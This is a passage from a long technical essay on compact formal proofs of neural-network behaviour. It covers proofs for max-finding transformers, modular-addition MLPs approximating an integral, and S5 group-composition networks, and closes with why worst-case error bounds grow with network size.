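The proofs are also less formal than the certificates that Marabou produces. C is ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and Gross and colleagues proved the theorems about it on paper, though Gross told Filan that a proof assistant could handle both the code and the proofs. Some of the written proofs for the sub-cubic programs are only sketches. The theorems are about real numbers, while C and the networks use floating-point arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the difference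 to future work. Anyone relying on a bound therefore has to trust the code, the arithmetic and the written proof. Formalising Q once would remove the need to trust the written proof for every network of this design.

People also had to design each program by hand around what they knew about the task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross worked on, describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. The errors are still too large for the method to prove anything useful about a whole model.

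The network's biggest simplification is that it has no MLP layer. A few tables therefore capture everything the network does with a token, and the only nonlinear step is a softmax. The softmax produces weighted averages, which made the three-number argument possible. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of everything attention has gathered, so its effect on a list is not an average of its effects on simpler lists.

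## Shortening a proof through a nonlinear layer

The proofs by Gross and colleagues could use a few small tables because consecutive linear steps merge into one. A ReLU between the steps prevents this merging. ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, so adding a neuron's responses to two separate inputs doesn't give its response to both together.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that a chain of k linear steps, each with an m-by-m table, reduces to a single table of m² numbers. With ReLUs between the steps, all km² numbers matter, and the number of possible on-off patterns of the neurons multiplies with each layer. Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. Yip and colleagues looked for a short proof about one MLP layer in a network simple enough to understand completely.

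### Adding numbers on a circle

Yip and colleagues' networks add two whole numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each is a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. Every attention weight is fixed at ½, which makes attention linear and leaves the ReLU as the only nonlinear step. After training, the networks were right on all 59² = 3,481 pairs. Brute force proves this almost instantly, so the experiment tested whether a proof could handle the MLP without running every input.

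Earlier researchers had worked out the MLP's inputs and outputs. The method resembles adding hours on a clock face. The hours 4 and 6 lie at 120° and 180°, and their midpoint is 150°. Doubling it gives 300°, which is 10 o'clock. For 11 and 3, the midpoint is 30°, and doubling it gives 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is again the right sum on a clock.

The network has 59 positions on its circle and uses several circles at once. At frequency 12, for example, each number lies 12/59 of a turn beyond the one before it. With k = 2π × 12/59, the number a lies at angle ka. Attention averages the points for a and b, which gives a point at angle k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The MLP doubles the angle, and the final multiplication compares the result with the angle kc of each possible answer c. The logit for c is then proportional to

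|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum.

Every step except doubling the angle is linear. A linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, but doubling the angle sends them to the same point, so the MLP must do the doubling. The earlier researchers confirmed this by running every input through the MLP. That check is as long as a brute-force proof, and it doesn't explain how 512 neurons double an angle.

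### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues studied one network and found that it uses four frequencies, 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each neuron is associated mainly with one of them. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the neuron's input, and one frequency, almost always the same one, accounts for more than 98% of the variation in its output weights.

The neurons in one frequency's group differ in phase, which is how far a wave is shifted along the circle. A neuron's input is a wave with phase φ, and its output weights, read across the possible answers, form another wave with phase ψ. The output phase turned out to be almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99 for frequency 12). Leaving out the distance from the centre, which is the same for every neuron in the group, neuron i therefore adds about

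wᵢ × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) × cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit for c, where wᵢ is the neuron's overall strength.

The phases in a group are spread around the whole circle. Adding up the neurons therefore amounts to estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, as in a first calculus course. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with wᵢ as its width and the product of the two waves as its height. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

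∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The inputs a and b are inside the ReLU on the left side. The right side has no ReLU and is the formula that picks out the correct sum.

To see why this works, substitute θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The ReLU term becomes ReLU(cos θ), and the other wave becomes cos(2θ + k(c − a − b)). The integral still covers one full turn, so it doesn't matter where on the circle it starts. Expanding the second wave gives a sin 2θ part, which cancels between θ and −θ, and a cos 2θ part, which leaves

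cos(k(a + b − c)) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ.

The remaining integral is ⅔ for every input, so a proof has to deal with the nonlinear function only once. Gross told Filan that this argument hardly depends on which nonlinear function the network uses, as long as the remaining integral is positive.

*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a workshop version of the work, contrasts this account with the common idea that neurons are on-off switches. Here the neurons double the angle only as a group, and no single neuron detects anything recognisable.

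### Bounding the error from the phases

A real group has only about 128 neurons, so its sum differs somewhat from the integral. To bound the difference, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so a proof can store its effect in a table, and its integral is zero. Apart from a constant factor, the other half gives the curve

h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ).

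The slope of h is never steeper than 2. Up to signs, it has the form sin u cos v + 2 cos u sin v, which is at most √(sin²u + 4cos²u) ≤ 2 for any a, b and c.

This is enough to bound the error of each rectangle. At a distance x from φᵢ, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. If the rectangle has width w and φᵢ is in the middle, the total error across it is at most w²/2. For 128 equal rectangles, each centred on its phase, w is about 0.049 and the errors add up to at most 0.15. In a trained network the widths vary and the phases aren't centred, so the total is larger, but the calculation is the same. Another term, wᵢ|ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| for each neuron, allows for output phases that aren't exactly 2φᵢ.

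The calculation uses only the neurons' phases and widths, not the inputs, so a single pass over the neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. Brute force would compute 512 activations for each of 3,481 pairs, or about 1.8 million in all.

To judge the result, Yip and colleagues divided the errors by 0.85, the average size of the integral. Assuming that this part of the layer outputs zero would give an average error of 0.85, so a relative error of 1 or more would make the bound vacuous.

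| Frequency | True relative error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so the integral does say something provable about the layer. The true errors come from running every input.

The account doesn't fit every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies, counting each network's separately. For 295 of these, the sum was close to the integral, with all measured errors below 0.1. The median bound for these 295 was 0.40, or 0.47 as a relative error after dividing by 0.85. This median covers only cases where brute force had already shown that the explanation worked well.

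### Why the bound is so loose

The proved bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors, partly because the proof assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere and adds up all the errors as if they had the same sign. Where the curve is straight, a centred rectangle is too high on one side of its midpoint and too low on the other by the same amount. The true error there is zero, but the proof counts both sides. Errors also cancel between neighbouring rectangles, when too much width in one part of the circle makes up for too little in the next. Yip and colleagues couldn't find a quick way to calculate how much cancels.

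Gross told Filan that the researchers know which phases the network learned, but not why those phases approximate the integral so well. Even spacing doesn't explain it. In the frequency-12 group, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, so these are only slightly more regular than chance.

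Later experiments suggest that training nevertheless arranges the neurons better than chance would. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) studies networks with 256 ReLU neurons that add modulo 97. Their input weights look more like square waves than smooth ones, but the output phase is again the sum of the two input phases, which is the doubling rule when both inputs have the same phase. Networks that Swaroop built from perfect cosine waves with random phases averaged 97.9% accuracy. When the waves had frequencies and phases copied from trained networks, accuracy on pairs held out from training was 99.96%. Something about the learned arrangement makes the errors cancel, and a tighter proof would have to use it.

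Swaroop also proves that the accuracy of the random-phase networks becomes perfect as the number of neurons grows without limit, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for addition modulo any odd prime. These theorems explain why the method can work, but they don't bound the error of any particular trained network. With 128 neurons, the random-phase cosine networks were right only 75% of the time.

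### From one layer to the whole network

A bound on the MLP's error doesn't by itself prove that the network adds correctly. If every logit may be wrong by up to ε, the correct answer is guaranteed to have the highest logit only if it leads by more than 2ε. A rough calculation suggests that the bounds in the table are too loose to prove this. When the two inputs are equal, every frequency is at full strength. If the network also gives its four frequencies equal weight, then before dividing by 0.85, the correct answer leads its closest rival by about 2.8, while twice the sum of the four proved bounds is about 3.7. The true errors would reduce the lead by only about 0.3.

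The bound also leaves out the skip connection around the MLP, which has little effect on the logits, and most neurons' weak response at double their main frequency, which matters more. When a and b lie at nearly opposite points on a circle, their average is close to the centre and the main signal almost disappears. Yip and colleagues show that the double-frequency response raises the correct logit in exactly these cases. This helps explain why the network's logits fit cos(k(a + b − c)) alone better than the formula that includes the distance from the centre (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). A proof that treats the response as unexplained error would have to assume that it lowers the correct logit when a and b are nearly opposite.

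The short calculation also takes the phases and widths as given. A complete proof must show that they describe the actual weights, and must do so quickly enough to preserve the time saved. Yip and colleagues expect this to be fairly straightforward but leave it to future work, along with a bound that includes every term.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proved accuracy bounds for whole networks with one ReLU layer. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, its method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than brute force.

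Both projects relied on tasks with an exact mathematical symmetry and on a lot of manual work. Language models have no known formula of this kind, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a cruder approximation that works for any ReLU layer. For each neuron and each input, it keeps only the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and counts the rest as error. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so if the largest contribution is 5 and the others are 0.5 and −0.3, the activation must be within 0.8 of 5.

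This works better the more the largest feature dominates. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes short stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, on average. Penalising the other contributions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activations. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model.

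*BlockCert* (2025) reports certified limits on how quickly the outputs of selected MLP layers can change in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. These limits hold only near particular inputs. The paper's bound on the whole model also depends on errors measured on a sample of text, so it is not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside that sample.

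## What a proof shows about an explanation, and what it leaves out

Researchers sometimes explain the same kind of network in incompatible ways. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed an algorithm to explain how small networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. A year later Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for the same task. Wu and colleagues then developed a third explanation and turned it and Stander's into proofs of accuracy. This makes it possible to compare two explanations, whereas Gross and colleagues had tested only one.

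### Reordering five objects

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the additions on a clock face. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing reordering y and then reordering x has the same effect as a single reordering, x⋆y, which the network has to output. The order matters. If y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3, then doing y first moves the object in place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3. Doing x first would leave that object in place 2 at the end.

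There are 120² = 14,400 pairs of inputs. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on 40% of them, each network with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. For each possible answer z, a network computes

logit(z) = b(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron therefore has three lists of 120 numbers, one each for x, y and z. An explanation has to show how these lists work together to favour the right answer.

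Chughtai and colleagues started from representations, which assign a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for x⋆y. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. They found that each neuron's lists came from the entries of a single irreducible representation, and concluded that the network multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. They did not explain how a layer of ReLUs could multiply matrices.

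Stander and colleagues studied cosets, here typically batches of 24 reorderings that all send a given object to the same place. A neuron's numbers for x and for y stay nearly constant within such batches, and they cancel whenever the right answer belongs to a particular batch. The neuron's output weights are lower for that batch than for other answers, so an active neuron is evidence against those 24 answers, and the network works by elimination.

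Both observations about the neurons are correct, according to Wu and colleagues, but neither shows how the neurons fit together. In the simplest version of the new explanation, the network attaches five numbers, a₁ to a₅, to the five places. It has 25 neurons, one for each combination of a starting place j and a final place i. Reordering y moves the object in place j to some middle place q. Reordering x moves whatever is in some middle place p to place i. The neuron's activation is

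ReLU(a_p − a_q),

and it lowers the logit of every answer that moves an object from j to i.

If the right answer moves an object from j to i, then p and q are the same place and the activation is 0, so the right answer loses no points. For a wrong answer, five neurons matter, one for each object. Across these five, p and q each take every middle place once, so the five differences add up to zero. They aren't all zero, because the answer puts at least one object in the wrong place and the five numbers are all different. At least one difference is therefore positive, and the wrong answer loses points.

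For example, suppose the five numbers are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. If a wrong answer swaps the final places of two objects whose middle places have the numbers 1 and 4, the differences are 3 and −3, and the answer loses 3. Every wrong answer loses at least 1, the smallest gap between any two of the numbers.

In terms of representations, the five places are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each reordering's matrix moves these points onto one another. With four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. The trained networks contain several circuits of this kind, some with other sets of points. They also contain a circuit that tracks whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

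The new explanation accounts for the cosets, since a neuron's response to y depends only on where y moves one object. It also shows that the ReLUs compare two numbers. The observations behind the two older mechanisms are compatible, though the mechanisms themselves may be inconsistent with each other, as *Evaluating Explanations* describes them. Wu and colleagues prove that lists with both properties must come from a set of points that the matrices permute.

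### Two explanations as bounds

The verifier takes a network's weights and a description that applies the explanation to that network by labelling each neuron with its representation and its points. From the description it builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. For each pair of inputs, it then calculates how much of this margin the real network could lose because it differs from the idealised one. If the margin is 10 and the possible loss is 7, the real network must be right on that pair. If the possible loss is 11, the verifier counts the pair as a failure, even if the network gets it right.

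Because of symmetry, the wrong answers score below the correct one by the same set of amounts for every x and y, though which wrong answer falls short by which amount varies. In the example above, the closest wrong answer always scores exactly 1 below the correct one. A single run of the idealised network is therefore enough to establish its margin on all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

Comparing the idealised network with the real one takes longer. The verifier still computes the neurons' activations for every pair, but it doesn't turn them into 120 logits, which would take more work. Instead, it multiplies the overall size of the activations by the largest difference in the output weights, adds similar terms for the other weights, and uses the total as a limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ. With m neurons and n group elements, the work grows with mn², compared with mn³ for brute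 force. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the proof goes into such error terms. The idealised network shows how the right answer can be computed, but explaining how this particular network computes it requires the error terms.

As with the programs for the largest of four numbers, a false description can lower the proved accuracy but can't make the bound false.

The proved accuracy was 0% for every network with the coset explanation and averaged 50.4% with the new explanation. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, while brute force took 2.20 seconds and proved 100% accuracy.

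The bound was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others, so few were near that 50.4% average. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation. In some, the five numbers varied from neuron to neuron. Others lacked neurons for some of the combinations of places, and may instead approximate the full sum, as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. The other 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%. They account for all of the overall average, so the proofs guaranteed practically nothing about the 45 that departed from the explanation.

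Proof and inspection agree here partly because the shortcut of running the idealised network once gives a good bound only if the numbers match and no neurons are missing. Still, all 100 networks fitted both of the older observations, and no one noticed that some worked differently until the proofs failed. The networks whose numbers varied also tended to have larger weights and less confidence in the right answers, which suggests that training had left them with a worse solution.

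The coset explanation failed because it leaves too much unspecified. It specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is when they don't. If the sum were also close to zero for many other answers, the network would perform badly. The explanation specifies that the output weights are lower for one batch of answers, but not by how much, and it omits the constants b(z), which turn out to be large. A verifier has to assume the worst about everything left unspecified. The idealised coset networks did have positive margins, but the possible losses were far larger. Training networks without the constants didn't help.

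This doesn't make the coset observations false, since they follow from the better explanation. Wu and colleagues wrote both verifiers, and they acknowledge that some of the coset verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Someone who preferred the coset explanation might find a better way to turn it into a proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites the experiment as evidence that more detailed explanations give better bounds. It is good evidence, but it comes from comparing one pair of explanations for one family of tasks.

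The new explanation also has a narrow range. It fits fewer networks on the group of 60 even reorderings of five objects, where 78% do not fit it. Even for S₅, two attempts to bound the networks' loss, which depends on their confidence as well as their accuracy, produced no useful bound.

### An intervention that both algorithms pass

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The coset explanation can't be true of those networks because 53 is prime, so the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one, which gives no useful cosets.

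| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of the weights for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both x and y | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Every change has the same kind of effect on both tasks, and the new explanation shows why the last two do no harm. The five differences for any answer add up to zero, so the negative ones have the same total size as the positive ones. Reversing all the signs therefore leaves each wrong answer's loss unchanged, and using absolute values doubles it. The modular addition networks have a similar property, because the linear half of each ReLU cancels when the neurons are summed. These interventions test for a property that two different algorithms share, so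 passing them is weak evidence for either one.

If an intervention had gone the wrong way, that would have been strong evidence against the coset explanation. A tight bound from a short proof, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, because the real network has to stay close to the idealised one on nearly every input, which is unlikely to happen by luck if the explanation is badly wrong. A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be wrong, incomplete or just badly translated into a proof. Researchers can therefore use interventions to rule out explanations, and then use proofs to confirm the ones that survive.

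However, a tight bound supports only the parts of an explanation that the proof uses. For example, the cubic proof for the largest of four numbers doesn't use the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number, so it is no evidence for that finding.

Causal scrubbing is a more systematic kind of intervention. Researchers randomise everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. Gross pointed out to Filan that the whole network, offered as an explanation of itself, gets a perfect score on this test. Preferring explanations with fewer parts doesn't solve the problem, because a single part could contain the whole computation. Preferring shorter descriptions doesn't solve it either. If a network always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is short and accurate but leaves out how the network does it. Proof length avoids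 both problems because it measures the work needed to confirm that the explanation matches the network. Gross still thinks well of causal scrubbing, and expects that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like it, with that work added to the score.

### Proofs that explain nothing

Running these networks on every possible input proves their exact accuracy but doesn't show how they work. *Evaluating Explanations* discusses this case as the "straightforward explanation", a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is a formal proof that the network gives a certain output. It also meets the paper's four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, because it concerns the model itself, refers to real parts of it, gives an unbroken chain of causes and makes testable predictions. But it is a poor explanation, because it is as complicated as the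 network, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new.

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between laws and generalisations that are true by coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. It may be equally true that every member of a certain school board was bald in 1964, but nothing about the school board made it so. A brute-force theorem is like the school board claim because it establishes that the network is right on 14,400 pairs without giving any reason that connects them. The argument that five differences add up to zero gives one reason why the network is right on all of those pairs.

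An explanation can also account for facts that a theorem about accuracy doesn't cover. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of S₅ much more often than the other, although the matrices are the same size. The new explanation explains why, since the common one needs a set of only five points, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the fewer points one needs, the more often networks learn it. *Evaluating Explanations* calls this virtue fruitfulness and counts it among the three most important in an explanation, along with simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil its predictions. The coset explanation is weak by that standard, since many different sets of weights would fit it equally well.

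The paper rates compact proofs favourably because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. One of its two authors, Louis Jaburi, also worked on the group networks, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. The reasoning is limited, though, because a proof about a fixed set of inputs tests how well an explanation fits those inputs, while fruitfulness concerns what lies beyond them.

### The same theorem for different algorithms

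Brute force shows 100% accuracy for both the 55 networks that fit the new explanation and the 45 that don't, so it can't distinguish between them. The faster proof contains more information because it compares the real weights with those of the idealised network, but the final bound alone doesn't show that comparison.

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a theorem of representation theory shows that the algorithm gives the right answer, but the finding that trained networks use it is empirical. The representations a network uses also vary with its random starting point, and nobody can yet predict which ones it will use. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the empirical claim by studying mathematically what networks learn in training for arbitrary finite groups. Such results are about networks in general, so proving something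 about one trained network still requires examining its weights.

The algorithm a network uses matters most for inputs that a proof doesn't cover. *Math for AI safety* notes that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm they learned. For the S₅ networks, brute force checks all 14,400 input pairs, so no inputs fall outside the proof. When a network's range of inputs is open-ended, a theorem about one set of inputs doesn't establish how the network behaves on the rest, but a correct explanation gives some basis for predicting it.

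Explaining is also easier than proving because an explanation can leave out whatever seems not to matter. In the interview with Filan, Gross compared this with biology. Describing the processes of growth is enough to explain how a person grows, but proving that the person will grow would also require showing that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Gross said interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the structure that is there and little on ruling out structure that would produce some other behaviour.

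Of the 55 group networks in which inspection found no departure from the explanation, about ten had a proved accuracy below 95%, although brute force showed that they made practically no mistakes. An interpretability researcher could reasonably say that the explanation fits these networks, but the verifier could not rule out that their small irregularities add up to a wrong answer.

### Does a short proof require understanding?

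Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that finding proofs of a reasonable size is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can find them without understanding the network. His main evidence is that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he discovered something about the network that he had not understood, as with the neurons' phases in the modular addition networks.

A proof that takes much less work than running the network on every input has to cover many inputs at once, which is possible only if the network treats those inputs alike in some relevant way. If the bound is also tight, the proof must exploit regularities in the network, but it doesn't follow that anyone knows what they are.

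Ordinary verifiers are an obvious counterexample to Gross's claim, because they prove local robustness without anyone knowing the network's algorithm, and developers can train networks to make such proofs easier. Gross can reply that these proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods, whereas his claim is about performance across very different inputs. That reply is fair for the networks people have studied so far, but it is weaker if developers can also train a network until some general-purpose method gives a good bound on its overall performance. Its developers would know that training had made its behaviour regular enough to prove the bound, but they might not know what the regularities were. Gross has advised projects that pursue something similar by fine-tuning networks to suppress irrelevant noise.

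Deciding what counts as a regularity raises a similar difficulty. Gross uses the word "symmetry" broadly, for any case in which the network handles inputs in the same way despite some differences between them, such as two capitalisations of the same word or a pair of synonyms. People recognise these at once, but a proof doesn't need recognisable categories. Suppose a program searched through a network's weights and found thousands of unrelated-looking sets of inputs that the network happens to treat alike. If checking the list took much less work than running the inputs, the list would make a good short proof, but hardly anyone would call it an explanation.

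Existing proofs already contain some material found by search, such as the table of gaps in the shorter proofs for networks that find the largest of four numbers. For the group networks, Wu and colleagues generated each network's description automatically, running the process several times and keeping the description that gave the highest bound. In both projects, people designed the verifier around an algorithm they understood, but a more powerful search could automate more of that design.

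Gross and Filan discussed what would happen if an AI system produced short proofs about a large model, but a person who read them felt they understood the model no better. Gross said such a proof would at least settle whether a compact explanation exists. The remaining problem would be to translate the mathematics into something a person can understand, and he was optimistic about solving it if the proof was short enough.

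*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives this optimism some theoretical support. It derives a condition under which compressing a model's description guarantees explanations that are more concise and closer to human ones. But proof length measures the work of establishing what the model does on all its inputs, and a shorter description doesn't always mean a shorter proof. A program with a loop may be a few lines long and run for hours, and unless someone finds a shortcut, a proof has to follow every step. Conversely, replacing a network with a much wider one in which only a few neurons are active at a time makes the description longer but can reduce the work for each input, so a proof about the wider network could be shorter.

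## Why worst-case bounds become useless as networks grow

Many of the proofs about trained networks give bounds far below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues trace much of this gap to structureless errors, which are small deviations, with no known pattern, from an explanation of the network. These errors may be harmless in the network itself, but proving that can be very hard.

Suppose an explanation accounts for most of a logit but leaves out 10,000 small contributions. Each is +0.01 or −0.01, and the signs change from input to input. If the signs behave like independent coin flips, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and it exceeds 5 on fewer than one input in a million. But a proof that uses only the size of each contribution must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a bound of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the right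 answer normally leads by 5, these contributions almost never cause a mistake, but the bound is too loose to prove that the answer is right.

Computing the exact sum for a single input takes 10,000 additions, but repeating them for every input is brute force again. If someone first proved that the signs are independent over random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality would show that the sum exceeds 5 on fewer than one input in 100,000. In a trained network, though, all the signs come from the same input and the same weights, and a sample in which they look independent doesn't prove that they are.

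The problem gets worse as networks grow, because the worst-case sum of n such errors grows with n, while the typical sum grows with √n. The worst case is 10 times the typical sum with 100 errors and 1,000 times with a million.

### How errors multiply

Errors also pass from one layer to the next. Suppose ten copies of the network that computes max(1.01x, y) form a chain, with each output becoming the first input of the next copy. The final output can reach 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105. The chain reaches this worst case when the first input is 1 and all the others are 0.

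Now let the weights alternate between 1.01 and 1/1.01. Each increase cancels at the next step, so the final output never exceeds 1. A proof that uses the exact weights can show this, but one that assumes only that every weight is within 1% of 1 must still allow for an output of 1.105.

The same thing happens with tables of weights. Write each table as S + E, where S is the simple part that an explanation describes and E is the remainder. Multiplying two tables gives

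(S₁ + E₁)(S₂ + E₂) = S₁S₂ + S₁E₂ + E₁S₂ + E₁E₂.

The explanation covers only S₁S₂, so the other three terms are error. To bound them, let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which the table A can stretch a vector. Two rules always hold:

‖A + B‖ ≤ ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ and ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ × ‖B‖.

If every S stretches vectors by at most s and every E by at most e, then the error in a product of n tables is at most

(s + e)ⁿ − sⁿ.

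With s = 1 and e = 0.1, the limit is 0.46 for 4 tables, 5.7 for 20 and about 13,800 for 100.

The second rule is exact only if some vector that the first table stretches most comes out pointing in the direction that the next table stretches most. This alignment is unlikely when the remainders have no pattern, but a proof can't rule it out without examining the product.

Cruder bounds are even looser. Suppose a table has d columns and every entry is +1/√d or −1/√d, with random signs. Multiplying the entries in one row by d numbers of size 1, also with random signs, and adding the products typically gives a result of size about 1. Replacing every entry with its absolute value gives a limit of √d. This limit is about 6 times the typical result for a network of width 32 and 64 times for a network of width 4,096, and the same loss can recur at every multiplication.

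### Measurements on one attention table

In the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the table of attention scores is a product of four smaller tables. Gross and colleagues split each smaller table into its one or two largest simple patterns plus a remainder. Multiplying out these sums gives 36 terms. All but one have at least one simple pattern as a factor, so a short proof can calculate them exactly. The last term is the product of the four remainders, whose entries look like random noise.

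This last term matters to the extent that it can change the difference between two attention scores in the same row. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the true maximum of that change is 1.85. The table compares it with the limits from several shortcuts. The last column converts each limit into the scale of the task, where raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 before the network divides the scores by √32.

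| How the proof bounds the last term | Limit on the difference | Equivalent gap between input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part, then bound row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four remainders, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, one remainder at a time | 97 | 14 |
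| Root of the sum of squared entries of each remainder, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The limit of 97 comes from a method that reads each weight about once, so its proof is close to the shortest possible. The method replaces three of the four remainders with their absolute values, which discards all the cancellation within them. The resulting limit is 52 times the true value, or a factor of about 3.7 for each of the three multiplications.

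Gross and colleagues call the resulting accuracy bound trivial, although it isn't quite vacuous. With a limit of 97, a number 13 below the largest might still get more attention than the largest, so the proof can cover only lists in which every smaller number is at least 14 below the largest. About 40% of all lists meet this condition. The largest number must also get several times as much attention as the others, which rules out some of these lists. This fits the average proved accuracy of 31.6%. With a limit of 2,732, no two numbers from 0 to 63 would be far enough apart.

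Multiplying the tables out avoids the problem but makes this part of the proof longer. The four tables contain 6,144 numbers, and multiplying the tables together takes about 262,000 multiplications. When Filan asked what was wrong with that, Gross agreed that it isn't too bad, even for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The length becomes a serious problem when there are nonlinear functions between the tables, because considering all the ways they might interact can take as long as running the model on every input.

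The alternative is to bound each layer separately. *Interactions between crosscoder features* does this in its outline of a proof built from a crosscoder. Let εₗ be the limit on the error after layer l, and let δₗ be the new error that the layer's own approximation adds. Then

εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01. If every K is 1, the limit after 30 layers is 0.3. If every K is 2, it is about 10.7 million. The network may magnify typical differences very little, but K describes the worst difference in the worst direction.

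The slides *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) list this exponential growth with depth as an open problem, separate from the noise.

### Proving that there is no pattern

ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. A proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound.

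Behind this lies a more general difficulty, which is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. ARC gives several examples where mathematicians and scientists regard a proof as out of reach:

- The digits of π appear to be as evenly mixed as random digits, so that a tenth of them are zeros in the long run.
- The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple rule: halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Every starting number seems to reach 1 eventually. Some natural generalisations of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.
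- Certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into short strings of bits, produce outputs that look random.
- A gas spreads through a room, even in a formal model where every molecule follows exact laws.

In each case, a convincing informal argument treats the unknown details as random, but no one has proved that they contain no hidden pattern.

The first two examples involve infinitely many digits or starting numbers, so no finite amount of checking can settle them. A network with fixed numerical precision and a limit on input length has finitely many inputs, so any true statement about its outputs on those inputs can be proved by running it on every one. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, this would take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ runs. The open question is whether a proof short enough to check exists.

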